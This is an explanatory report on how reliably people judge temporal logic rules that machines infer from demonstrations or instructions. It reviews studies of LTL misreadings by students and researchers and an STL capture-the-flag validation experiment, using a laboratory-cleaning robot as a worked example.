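# How reliably people validate temporal logic rules inferred by machines

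## What is inferred, what is shown, and what a person is asked to judge

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must, may or must not happen over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about computer programs, and engineers have since used it to write requirements that a machine can check. Roboticists adopted it later because a task with several stages ("fetch the key, open the door, stay off the stairs throughout") is easier to express as a short logical formula than as a numerical reward. Writing the formulas remains difficult, so over the past decade researchers have built systems that produce them. A person demonstrates the task, sorts examples into good and bad, or describes the task in English, and the system returns a formula. The person then has to confirm that the formula matches what they meant. The common claim that such task models are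 auditable depends on how well people do this.

### Traces and operators

A trace is one behavior, recorded or imagined, written as a sequence of steps. At each step, each basic statement, called a proposition, is either true or false. For a robot that works near a laboratory, the proposition *lab* could be true at any step when the robot is inside the laboratory, and *clean* could be true at any step when someone finishes cleaning the laboratory. In the trace "nothing, clean, lab", neither proposition is true at the first step, a cleaning finishes at the second, and the robot is in the laboratory at the third.

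Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes such sequences. It has the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. The readings below closely follow those of Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how students and researchers misunderstand LTL.

| Formula | Operator | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds at this step and every later one |
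| F p | eventually | p holds at this step or some later one |
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | until | q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that |

The until operator needs the most care. Formally, p U q holds at step i if there is a step j ≥ i where q holds, and p holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. A trace in which p holds forever but q never does therefore breaks the rule. From step j onward, p can be true or false.

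LTL formulas traditionally describe infinite traces, but robot tasks end. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, Neider and Roy (2025) note a growing interest in finite traces, where X p is false at the last step. Choosing finite or infinite traces can change which formulas mean the same thing. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) give the standard example in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*. FG p ("from some point on, p forever") and GF p ("p again and again without end") differ on infinite traces, but on finite ones both mean "p holds at the last step". The choice does not affect the laboratory example.

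Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously. Its propositions compare a measured value with a threshold, and its temporal operators can carry a time interval. G(x ≤ 1) means that the signal x never rises above 1. F[0,15] p means that p is true at some moment in the next 15 seconds, and p U[0,15] q means that q becomes true within 15 seconds and p holds until then. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), a robot has to reach a lamp within 15 seconds while avoiding walls and water. The formula for reaching the lamp covers only the deadline, so avoiding the walls and water requires separate clauses of the form "always not in water". STL also defines robustness, a number that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a rule.

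A person can understand a clause without being able to judge whether it is right. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) quote a machine-learned formula that contains G[470,491](z < 1.69). Anyone who knows the definitions can read this as "between times 470 and 491, z stays below 1.69." But judging whether 1.69 is the right threshold, or 491 the right end time, requires knowledge of the system that the formula does not contain.

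### The laboratory rule

Suppose the person wants the robot to stay out of the laboratory until someone has cleaned it, and to get there in the end. In LTL:

(¬lab U clean) ∧ F lab

Now suppose the system infers this instead:

F clean ∧ F lab

The inferred formula, F clean ∧ F lab, requires a cleaning to finish and the robot to visit the lab at some point, in any order. Both this formula and the intended rule hold on the trace "nothing, clean, lab", where the robot enters the lab only after the cleaning. On "lab, clean, lab", the inferred formula still holds because a cleaning and a visit both occur, but the intended rule fails because the robot was already inside at step one.

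Until requires that the cleaning happen, so every trace that satisfies the intended rule also satisfies the wrong one. Correct demonstrations therefore can't rule out F clean ∧ F lab, however many the person gives. Only a bad behavior marked as bad can do that, and most behaviors don't distinguish the two formulas. With two propositions there are four possible states per step and 64 traces of three steps. The wrong formula allows 49 of them and the intended rule allows 35, so they disagree on 14.

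### Where the formulas come from

Systems that learn from demonstrations usually consider only certain kinds of rule. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) assumes that a task combines conditions that hold throughout, subtasks that must happen eventually, and orderings between subtasks. Here, F clean and F lab are the eventual subtasks and ¬lab U clean is the ordering, so an inference that misses the ordering produces the wrong formula. The method returns a probability distribution over formulas rather than a single one. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) had a robot set a dinner table by acting on such a distribution, inferred from people's demonstrations.

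When several formulas fit the demonstrations equally well, an inference method needs another way to choose among them. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) favors the more restrictive formula, which would favor the intended laboratory rule over the loose one. But if the robot happened to avoid the corridor in every demonstration, the same preference would favor the unintended rule "never enter the corridor," which also fits and is even more restrictive.

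Other systems learn from traces that a person has labeled acceptable or unacceptable, searching for a formula that holds on all the acceptable traces and none of the unacceptable ones. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, also let the user constrain the formula itself. Many methods look for the smallest formula that fits, because a long one can always fit by listing the differences between the examples. This can mislead when there are few examples. Suppose a person marks "nothing, clean, lab" as acceptable and three steps of nothing as unacceptable. F lab, F clean and X clean all fit, each with a single operator. If the person also marks "lab, clean, lab" as unacceptable, none of the three formulas fits. Neider and Roy point out that with only acceptable examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything.

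More examples help, up to a point. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) proves that for most fragments of LTL, no finite set of labeled finite traces distinguishes one formula from all others. Its simplest illustration also applies in the laboratory. A trace where the robot arrives after step n satisfies "the robot gets there eventually" but not "the robot gets there within n steps". One such example can rule out any given n, but no finite set can rule out every n. In practice, a system limits the size of the formulas it considers, which makes the problem finite but may exclude the right formula.

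Whether demonstrations can distinguish two formulas also depends on the environment. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, include a taxi simulation in which "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" have the same truth value on every possible run, since nobody can deliver a passenger without a pickup. Likewise, if the laboratory door stays locked until the cleaners finish, the two laboratory formulas are equivalent, and demonstrations in that building cannot tell them apart. In a building where the door is open, the formulas are no longer equivalent.

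The remaining route starts from an instruction in English. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives a typical example, in which "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" becomes F(red_room ∧ F green_room). The formula doesn't mention the box. Perhaps *green_room* stands for the box being there rather than the robot, but a reader of the formula alone couldn't know. English is also ambiguous about time. In "stay out until the lab is clean and get there within ten minutes", the ten minutes could run from now or from the end of the cleaning. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five sentences with several legitimate readings. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a reading the researchers had worked out by hand, and the main failure was attaching a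 condition to the wrong stretch of time. The test was very small, but a hurried reader would miss this type of error.

A person still has to check a rule inferred from several sources. Gupta and colleagues describe a web designer who wants a rule that whenever a user logs in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires. Given this description and some session logs, ChatGPT produced a formula that began with F (eventually) instead of G (always). Almost any log satisfies that formula, because F requires the "if someone logs in" statement to hold at only one step, and it holds at any step when nobody logs in. The researchers' tool repaired the formula into G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))), where p is logging in, q is continued use, r is expiry and s is logout. They describe this as arguably the better fit. Read literally, though, the second G requires a logout or expiry at or after every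 step from login onward, so a user who logs out and never returns breaks the rule.

### Validation and verification

Verification checks a system against a specification, which is one or more formulas stating which behaviors are allowed. A model checker, for instance, explores every possible run of a model of the system and either confirms that they all satisfy the specification or returns one that does not. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys how far such guarantees now extend to robots controlled by neural networks.

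Validation is the judgment that a specification matches what a person wants. A model checker cannot make this judgment because it has only the specification, not the person's intent. If a robot walks into the dirty laboratory, waits there for the cleaners and stays, a verifier checking F clean ∧ F lab will correctly report success. Greenman and colleagues write that a user who misunderstands a property has "no safeguards", since the tool applies it whether or not it describes the desired behavior. A proof based on an unvalidated formula may even be worse than no proof if it stops people from looking for errors.

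### Three questions a person may have to answer

Experiments on human understanding of these formulas ask people quite different things, and results on one task don't carry over automatically to another.

Greenman and colleagues asked people whether a trace satisfies a formula. In one of their examples, X(x or y) holds because the trace's second state contains x. Their traces had four states and a fifth that repeats forever. Checking a trace is mechanical. For ¬lab U clean, you find the first cleaning and check whether the robot was inside the lab at any earlier step. A computer does this instantly, so the reason to ask people is to find out whether they know what the operators mean.

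To validate a specification, a person has to judge whether every behavior it allows meets their goal. Siu and colleagues asked participants to make this judgment about a capture-the-flag game. Participants saw the starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, which counted as valid only if every plan satisfying it would win. They had to say whether the specification was valid, allowed a losing plan, or was impossible to satisfy.

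The goal question is harder than the trace question because it concerns a whole set of behaviors that the person is not shown. With only two propositions there are more than a million traces of ten steps. Nobody checks them one by one, so justifying a "yes" requires reasoning from the structure of the formula. One bad behavior that the formula allows is enough to justify a "no", but the person has to think of it unaided, and the way people normally picture a task makes this harder. Someone who reads F clean ∧ F lab will probably imagine a cleaning followed by a visit, since that is how people use a laboratory, and overlook that the formula also lets the robot enter before cleaning. The answer to the goal question also depends on facts outside the formula, such as where the opponents stand or whether the door locks.

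Even when a person correctly answers "yes" to the goal question, the formula may forbid behaviors that are just as acceptable as those it allows. For example, "The cleaning finishes at the very first step, and the robot gets to the laboratory eventually" would never let the robot in too early, but it is much stricter than what the person wanted. A formula fully matches what the person wanted only if it allows every acceptable behavior and no others. Roy and Huang hold that non-expert users cannot be expected to judge whether a formula captures their intentions precisely, so they design their learner to have users label single behaviors instead. They used a simulated teacher in all their experiments and did not test this on people.

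When the question is *which of these formulas do I mean?*, the system offers several candidates and the person picks one. This can lighten the work, because the person needs to understand only how the candidates differ, and the two laboratory formulas differ only in order. But the right formula may not be on the list. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues have a language model write roughly four candidates. People then choose indirectly, by accepting or rejecting behaviors that a program generates to distinguish the candidates. The procedure can eliminate every candidate, which they treat as useful because it means that either none of the formulas was right or the person's wishes were inconsistent.

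An experimenter must fix the goal in advance, for instance as "blue wins" or as a written description, to grade answers to the goal and choice questions. People working on their own tasks have no predefined goal to check their answers against, and may not have decided what they want.

### What the person sees

The system can show the person the formula itself, in logicians' notation, or redraw it without changing its content. One of the displays Siu and colleagues tried arranged the formula's parts as a decision tree.

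A system can also paraphrase the formula in English. The text display in the same study replaced the STL symbols with words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model that writes a formula also explain which part of the original requirement each piece came from, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a related system, nl2spec, which maps pieces of the instruction to pieces of the formula so that the user can settle ambiguities one at a time. Paraphrases are easy to read, but partly for that reason they can mislead. "Someone cleans the lab and the robot visits it" is a fair rendering of F clean ∧ F lab, but most English speakers will hear "and then", an order the formula doesn't specify. When one language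 model writes both the formula and its explanation, both may contain the same mistake.

Finally, the system can show example behaviors and ask whether they are acceptable. Prasad and colleagues favor this method, arguing that people asked to judge complex abstract statements tend to confirm them without much thought, as happens with security and medical alerts. Concrete examples avoid that, but each one covers very little. Of the 49 three-step traces that the wrong laboratory formula allows, 35 are acceptable. A person shown one of the 49 at random will see nothing wrong five times in seven, and three random traces will all look fine more than a third of the time. It therefore matters a great deal which examples the system picks.

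Whatever the display, a person can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means approving a specification that does not match the intent, such as F clean ∧ F lab, and false rejection means turning down one that does. A false rejection mostly wastes time, though it can also push the person toward a worse formula, while a false acceptance passes the mistake on to every later stage that relies on the formula. A single accuracy figure does not show which error people make. In a test where half the formulas are wrong, someone who approves everything scores 50 percent, the same as someone who tosses a coin scores on average, but the first person accepts every wrong formula and the second accepts about half of them.

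## How students and researchers misread LTL formulas

Someone who misreads a formula judges a different rule from the one the machine will follow. The most careful evidence on how well people read LTL comes from *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues. They began the project after two of them attended a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

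### Four rounds of questions

The study began in spring 2020, when 90 students in an upper-level applied logic course at a private US university wrote LTL questions for one another and answered them through a quiz system that favored questions on which people disagreed. Their answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions, some of which did not hold up later. In 2021, 57 students in the next run of the course answered 19 questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, including questions that had caused trouble the year before. That summer, 29 researchers with some exposure to LTL each answered nine questions from the same pool. Of these, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. On Zoom in 2022, 11 students talked through their answers to questions about a locomotive, so that the experimenters could tell careless slips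 from misconceptions.

From 2021 on, participants did three tasks: translating a formula into English, translating an English sentence into LTL, and saying whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. Writing LTL was by far the hardest. The students got 47 percent of their formulas wrong in both 2021 and 2022, and the researchers got 28 percent wrong. When translating LTL into English, the students got 23 percent wrong in 2021 and 24 percent in 2022, and the researchers got 15 percent wrong. Greenman and colleagues give no overall error rate for the trace task, but the errors they classify come to 64 of 513 answers by the 2021 students (roughly 12 percent), 4 of 116 by the researchers (3 percent) and 14 of 99 by the students who talked aloud (14 percent).

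When a system writes the formula, the person only has to read it, so the 15 to 24 percent range is more relevant here. It probably doesn't carry over to formulas in general. Greenman and colleagues kept many of their questions because people had disagreed about them, which pushes error rates up. But the formulas people had to read were short, with at most four temporal operators each, and the readers had either just studied LTL or encountered it in their research. The intended users of a robot that learns from demonstrations have usually done neither.

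### The misreadings one by one

Two of the experimenters sorted the wrong answers into types, revising their scheme until they agreed almost completely on a test set. Eight of the types are misconceptions about what a formula means. The table gives a formula and a short trace for each. Each trace lists the lights that are on at successive steps, and its last step repeats forever. The last column gives the correct answer, and a reader with the misconception gives the opposite one.

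| Type | Formula | Mistaken reading | Trace | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak U | red U blue | Red stays on until blue comes on, if blue ever does | red, red, red | No |
| Exclusive U | red U blue | Red must go off when blue comes on | red, red and blue, none | Yes |
| Implicit G | red | Red is always on | red, none | Yes |
| Implicit F | red | Red is on at some point | none, red | No |
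| Bad State Index | G(red → blue) | Whenever red is on, blue is on at the next step | red and blue, none | Yes |
| Bad State Quantification | (G red) U ¬red | Red stays on for a while, then goes off | red, red, none | No |
| Bad Prop | F red ∧ F green | Red comes on, and then green | green, red | Yes |
| Other Implicit | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on at exactly one step | red, none, red, none | Yes |

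Weak U was the most widespread of these mistakes among readers. Half of the 2021 students, 9 of the 11 who talked aloud, and two of the researchers showed it. One question exposes both mistakes about until. Its formula, (red U blue) ∧ G red, means that red is always on and blue comes on eventually. In the slides for the paper, Greenman and colleagues show two typical wrong translations. Someone with the Weak U idea writes "Red is always on" and omits blue, while someone with the Exclusive U idea concludes that nothing can satisfy the formula.

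Exclusive U comes partly from how English uses "until". *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on the same research by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, compares two sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" leaves open what happens once the battery is full. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" strongly suggests that the motor then stops. LTL's until always has the first, more permissive meaning, so *on U destination* allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

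The two mistakes would have different effects on how people judge the laboratory rule, (¬lab U clean) ∧ F lab. An Exclusive U reader would expect the robot to be in the laboratory at the step when the cleaning finishes, and so would reject a correct rule. A Weak U reader would think the first clause also allows the cleaning never to happen, but would approve the rule despite misunderstanding that clause. The misreading doesn't change what the full rule allows, because the second clause requires the robot to enter the laboratory eventually, and under either the weak or the correct reading of U, it can't enter before a cleaning.

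A formula with no temporal operator in front applies only to the first step, but some readers supply an unwritten "always" or "eventually". The formula red → XXX red means that if red is on now, it is on three steps from now. Four of the researchers and four of the students who talked aloud read it as a rule that applies every time red is on. People made the same mistake even more often when writing formulas. A missing "always" was the most common error in the English-to-LTL task, and it occurred at least once on every question.

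Reading an unwritten "always" into a formula may be the most dangerous error in the catalog for a person checking a robot's rules. Suppose the person wants the robot to stay off the stairs and reach the door, and a system returns ¬stairs ∧ F door. The formula looks right if the person assumes "always" applies to ¬stairs, but it forbids only starting on the stairs.

The cause of Implicit F errors is somewhat uncertain. A reader who accepts the trace "none, red" for the formula *red* might be reading a hidden "eventually" into the formula, or might think that checking can start partway through the trace. None of the students who talked aloud showed signs of the second belief.

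Bad State Index covers errors in which readers apply a constraint to the wrong step, typically because they read a plain "and" or "if … then" as "and then". Some confusion about timing seems to come from programming. One respondent objected that putting "next" before "eventually red" makes no sense, since "eventually red" should already have evaluated to true or false.

Bad State Quantification mostly shows up when people write formulas and add an operator that sounds right in English. Greenman and colleagues describe the formula in the table, (G red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable. In fact it holds on exactly the traces where red is off at the first step, because the until operator allows its right-hand side to hold immediately. That condition is still nothing like what the formula's writers meant, and the example illustrates how easily people make mistakes with until.

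The formula in the last row of the table is a common but incorrect attempt at "red is on at exactly one step". Twelve of the 2021 students, three of the students who talked aloud and even two formal methods researchers made this error. They seem to assume that "eventually" picks out the *first* time red is on, but it can refer to any later time, and nothing restricts what comes before it. A correct version is F red ∧ G(red → X G ¬red).

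Several people translated G(red → (X ¬red ∧ XX red)) as "red blinks forever", another error that Greenman and colleagues put under Other Implicit. The formula also holds if red never comes on. They suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

### Traces that do not match

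Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the trace-matching answers, separating traces that satisfied the formula from those that didn't. When the trace satisfied the formula, every group gave clearly more correct answers than wrong ones. When it didn't, there was no statistically significant difference between the numbers of correct and wrong answers from the students who talked aloud, and the 2021 students also found these cases harder. Siu and colleagues saw a parallel with the affirmation bias in their own experiment, where people judged STL rules for a game of capture the flag.

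The catalog suggests a less general explanation. Weak U and Implicit F make a formula look looser than it is, so on these questions they lead only to wrong "yes" answers on traces that don't match. They account for 41 of the 64 classified errors by the 2021 students and 11 of the 14 by those who talked aloud. Apart from nine Weak U errors, the smaller group made only five errors in its other 90 answers. With 11 people, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence in any case.

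These data could reflect either a general tendency to say yes or one widespread wrong idea about "until". The difference matters because a teacher can correct an idea about one operator, whereas a tendency to approve would affect every formula a person checks. Siu and colleagues also treat "the trace matches" as the counterpart of "the specification is valid", which is a loose analogy because a specification can be invalid even though most of the traces it allows are fine.

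### Rules for traces that end

Rules inferred from robot demonstrations usually concern finite traces, and some formulas have a different meaning on them. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested three groups on finite traces: two classes of UK computer science students taking a course on self-programming agents, and a group made up mainly of attendees at a research symposium on finite-trace logics. A fourth group, US students in an embedded systems course, answered questions about infinite-trace LTL, first after reading only a textbook and again after a lecture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

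| Group | Matching traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 (22 people) | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| UK students, 2024 (18) | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium (24) | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| US students, textbook only (31) | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| US students, after a lecture (24) | 20 | 39 | 63 |

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly, because the questions varied. The symposium attendees answered a random subset, many of them in a 15-minute slot, so the fact that they did worse than the students is probably weak evidence about expertise. The US students faced harder questions the second time. But the order of difficulty is the same in every row, and the US figures are the closest either study comes to measuring how newcomers perform. After reading a textbook chapter, people described formulas wrongly about half the time, and they were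 tested on only two formulas, neither of which contained the "until" operator.

Finite traces brought out two new kinds of error. Some respondents thought that red ∧ ¬X blue required a second step. In fact it holds on a single-step trace with red on, because any formula starting with X is false at the last step. The blinking formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) caused more trouble. It requires every red light to be followed by another two steps later, which is impossible on a finite trace unless red is never on. Seven respondents, one of them from the symposium group, still described it as a rule about blinking or gave a minimum length for the trace. Someone who wanted a blinking light could therefore reasonably approve this formula, even though it keeps the light off.

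The opposite error was to write a formula when the right answer was that LTL can't express the sentence. Asked to translate "green is on in the final state" into infinite-trace LTL, six people wrote FG green, although an infinite trace has no final state. No trace can reveal this mistake, because the problem is in the sentence they were asked to translate.

The study also added four types that apply to finite and infinite traces alike. One, Implicit Prefix, is the "exactly one step" error under a more precise name, and 14 people made it. The other three were rarer or limited to beginners:

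- In Spreading X, readers take XXX blue to mean that blue stays on for the next three steps. It concerns only the step three ahead, so blue → XXX blue holds on "blue, none, none, blue". Eleven answers to a question about red not staying on for three steps in a row contained the same idea, in the form G ¬XXX red, which forbids red at the fourth step and every later one.
- In Cycle G, people write G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) for a light that alternates. Because "always" applies at every step, the formula requires blue to be both on and off at step two, and it fails on the alternating trace that the writer had in mind. Only two people did this.
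- In Trace-Split U, people write (G green) U (G ¬green) for "green stays on, then goes off for good", as if each "always" covered only its own part of the trace. The formula fails on "green, green, none".

### The LTL Tutor

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that the same group built from the catalog. The tutor starts from a random formula and rewrites it according to known misconceptions to produce wrong answers. Suppose the question asks for a rule that every time the engine is on, the headlight must be on at that step or a later one. The right answer is G(engine → F headlight). Someone with the Implicit G misconception would choose the version without the G, and someone with Implicit F would choose the version without the F. A wrong choice therefore helps identify the learner's misconception.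 The tutor shows a trace on which the chosen and correct formulas differ, gives more weight to recent mistakes when it picks new questions, and after five wrong answers explains the learner's most likely misconception in words. Prasad and colleagues later used the same idea to generate rival formulas for people to choose between.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions in an LTL tutor and got 23 percent of them wrong. Implicit G accounted for the largest share of the errors (29 percent), followed by Other Implicit and Bad State Quantification. These shares don't measure how common each misconception is, since the tutor steers learners toward questions they are likely to miss.

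It is much less clear whether people improve by using the tutor. The 2025 paper reports no test of improvement. In a later talk, Prasad and colleagues describe a regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from the number of questions the learner has already answered, adjusting for the student and the difficulty of the formula, and they plot the result. This is a sensible first analysis, but even a clear upward slope would not show that the tutor caused the improvement. Many learners use it alongside a course and would improve anyway, and there is no comparison group that practiced another way. The tutor also never asks anyone to explain a formula in English, partly because software can't reliably grade the answers, so its data provide little evidence about the skill people need when a machine gives them a rule.

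### Other notations

LTL may be a bad notation for people to work with, and there is some evidence that even single words in a notation matter. In 2021 the students used a tool that writes X as "after", and several of them used the word to join two clauses, as English does ("red after not red"). The tool treated the space between two terms as "and", so it accepted what they wrote but produced a formula with a different meaning. The next year the course called the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped, and the maintainers of the underlying language, Alloy, agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

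Siu and colleagues summarize older experiments on Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's states and the operations that change them. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and co-workers found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about it as people reason about everyday language. For example, they treated a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. When a specification referred to real-world things, they relied on what they already knew about those things. The experiments also found that years of experience predicted accuracy best, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

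In 2014 Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results from students in a class on specification and verification. The students correctly answered 89 percent of questions about symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that students scored highest on recognizing symbols. That task is close to recall, while the questions about incomplete operations, on which students scored lowest, presumably require noticing what a specification leaves out.

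Another approach is to hide the logic behind property specification patterns, which are ready-made phrases for common temporal rules, such as "a cleaning precedes any visit". *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compared how well people understand rules in LTL, in patterns and in a query language for streams of events. In a companion experiment, reported in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 people wrote rules for business processes in the same three notations. The rules written as patterns were more often correct overall, although more advanced users seemed to do as well with the query language as with patterns.

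This result is encouraging for systems that build every rule from a few fixed kinds of clause, since they could print patterns instead of LTL. Readers would then at least not have to decode the "until" operator. But the result concerns writing rules, whereas validating an inferred rule requires reading it. An arbitrary learned formula also may not fit any pattern.

### Reading a formula and judging it

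The wrong laboratory rule, F clean ∧ F lab, has the same form as F red ∧ F green. When Greenman and colleagues gave the 57 students in 2021 a trace for F red ∧ F green in which green came before red, only one objected to the order. People who have studied LTL almost never read an order into such a formula. They might still accept F clean ∧ F lab as a rule for a robot, because in the matching task the experimenters supplied the trace that had green first.

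None of the three tasks measures whether people can come up with such a trace themselves. Greenman and colleagues mention this as a question for later studies, which could ask people to produce traces that satisfy a formula and traces that narrowly fail to. The limited evidence suggests that people may struggle to do this. Those who said that red blinks forever overlooked the trace in which it never comes on, which is the sort of case a person checking a rule has to find.

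A correct paraphrase is also weak evidence that someone understands a formula. A person can translate red U green word for word as "red is on until green is on" and still hold either of the wrong ideas about until, so Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions. A correct formula can hide a misunderstanding too. A few people wrote (x U y) ∧ F y, where F y is redundant because x U y already requires y to happen. They may have thought that until allows y never to happen.

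Misreading a formula is a good reason to distrust a person's approval of it, and the direction of the error suggests what will go wrong. People who read a formula as stricter than it is, as with Implicit G, tend to approve rules that permit too much, while people who read it as looser than it is, as with Weak U, tend to approve rules that forbid things they would have accepted. For rules about safety, approving one that permits too much is usually worse.

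Some disagreements about a formula come from ambiguous English rather than from misreading the LTL. One question in the writing task said "Blue will turn on". Greenman and colleagues meant that blue is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula in which blue is off first and then comes on. The researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading, gave it a separate label, and reworded their questions for the next round. If a robot's user says "the light will turn on" and gets back F light, the formula is right on one of these readings and too permissive on the other, and knowing LTL well won't help the user decide which one they wanted.

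## Judging whether STL rules will win a game of capture the flag

In a 2023 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to read STL rules for a simple game of capture the flag and judge whether a team that obeyed them was certain to win. Participants had to work out for themselves which behaviors the rules allowed by mistake. On average, they got 45 percent of the answers right.

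### The task

The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and carrying it back to its home region, and it must avoid the red team on the way. Each case showed a starting position and a specification that limited which plans the blue team could make. MIT News (2023) put the question in plain words: "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Participants chose one of three answers:

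- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each person saw a random 30 of the 60 cases. Half the specifications were valid, and the invalid ones were split unevenly between the two kinds. Some starting positions had no red agents, and participants knew that any red agents present never moved.

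Most participants were volunteers from the general public. To find experts, the researchers also emailed formal methods groups other than their own. Everyone answered questions about their education and experience with logic, then learned the game's rules, STL notation and how to read a decision tree, and practiced with feedback. They earned $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer, with another $25 for the highest score.

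The researchers created the cases for the experiment and do not describe any algorithm that learned the specifications from data. The study is therefore about the general kind of formula that inference methods return, and it can't show whether any particular method returns good ones.

Participants also judged the rules against a goal that the experimenters had set. In a 2024 follow-up, Siu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a specification guarantees a win can count as verification, since a computer that knows the game could do it. They use winning as a stand-in for a person's intent and argue that if people can't check such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with vague ones like "watch out for nearby cyclists." That seems likely for an unfamiliar system, but it is less obvious for people checking a rule about their own kitchen, where they know from experience what tends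 to go wrong.

### One case worked through

The following case is invented, and simpler than a full game. The grid has ten columns and ten rows, numbered from 0, and x and y are the column and row of a single blue agent. Blue starts in column 1, row 5. Home is columns 0 to 2, and the flag is in column 8, row 5. A red agent stands still between them in column 5, row 5. Blue moves one square per step, never diagonally, and has 30 steps. It loses if it enters the red agent's square or runs out of time. The specification is:

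F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 5) ∧ F[0,30](x ≤ 2) ∧ G[0,30] ¬(x = 5 ∧ y = 5)

Blue must be on the flag's square at some step, be at home at some step, and never be on the red agent's square. It's easy to picture a plan that meets these conditions, in which Blue goes around the red agent, picks up the flag, comes back and wins.

But blue starts at home, so the second clause is already true at step 0. If blue walks to the flag and stays there, the plan satisfies all three clauses, but blue loses. The right answer is therefore "invalid, because it allows a loss". The laboratory rule F clean ∧ F lab has the same fault, since it requires two events but doesn't specify their order.

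The quickest way to satisfy this formula takes nine steps and ends at the flag, so a planner designed to find short plans would pick a losing one.

Small changes to the time intervals produce the other answers. If blue must reach the flag between steps 0 and 15 and be home at some step between 16 and 30, the specification is valid, because blue now has to be home after reaching the flag. If blue must reach the flag by step 5, no plan can satisfy the rule, since the flag is seven columns away. If the clause about the red agent covers only steps 0 to 20, blue may walk into the red agent at step 25, so the specification allows a loss again.

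One losing plan that satisfies the specification is enough to show that the specification is invalid, but someone who hasn't found one can't tell whether none exists or they stopped looking too soon.

### Formula, indented English and decision tree

Each case appeared in one of three displays: the raw STL formula, an indented English version or a decision tree. In the English version, the invented rule would look roughly like this:

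```
All of the following:
    At some time from 0 to 30:
        x = 8
        and y = 5
    At some time from 0 to 30:
        x ≤ 2
    At every time from 0 to 30:
        not (x = 5 and y = 5)
```

Each node of the decision tree was a proposition. The reader starts at the top, checks whether a plan satisfies the first proposition, and follows the "yes" or "no" branch to the next. Some algorithms that learn STL rules return trees of this kind. For example, the learned formula with the clause z < 1.69 has the form (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃). Its tree has φ₁ at the top, φ₂ on the "yes" branch and φ₃ on the "no" branch. Machine learning researchers often call decision trees interpretable by nature.

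The researchers expected people to be more accurate and more confident with the English or the tree than with the raw formula, but they found no significant effect of display on accuracy. The study could still have missed a small difference. The 62 participants gave 1,860 answers, or about 620 per display if the displays came up equally often. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two displays would be roughly six percentage points either way. The English text could therefore have improved accuracy by three or four points without producing a significant result, but an improvement of 15 points would almost certainly have shown up.

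After the task, participants tended to rate the English text slightly above the formula and the tree, and several said it helped to see the meaning of each symbol spelled out. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest display and others the easiest. A survey alone would have put the English text first, but the people who liked it did not detectably judge the rules better with it.

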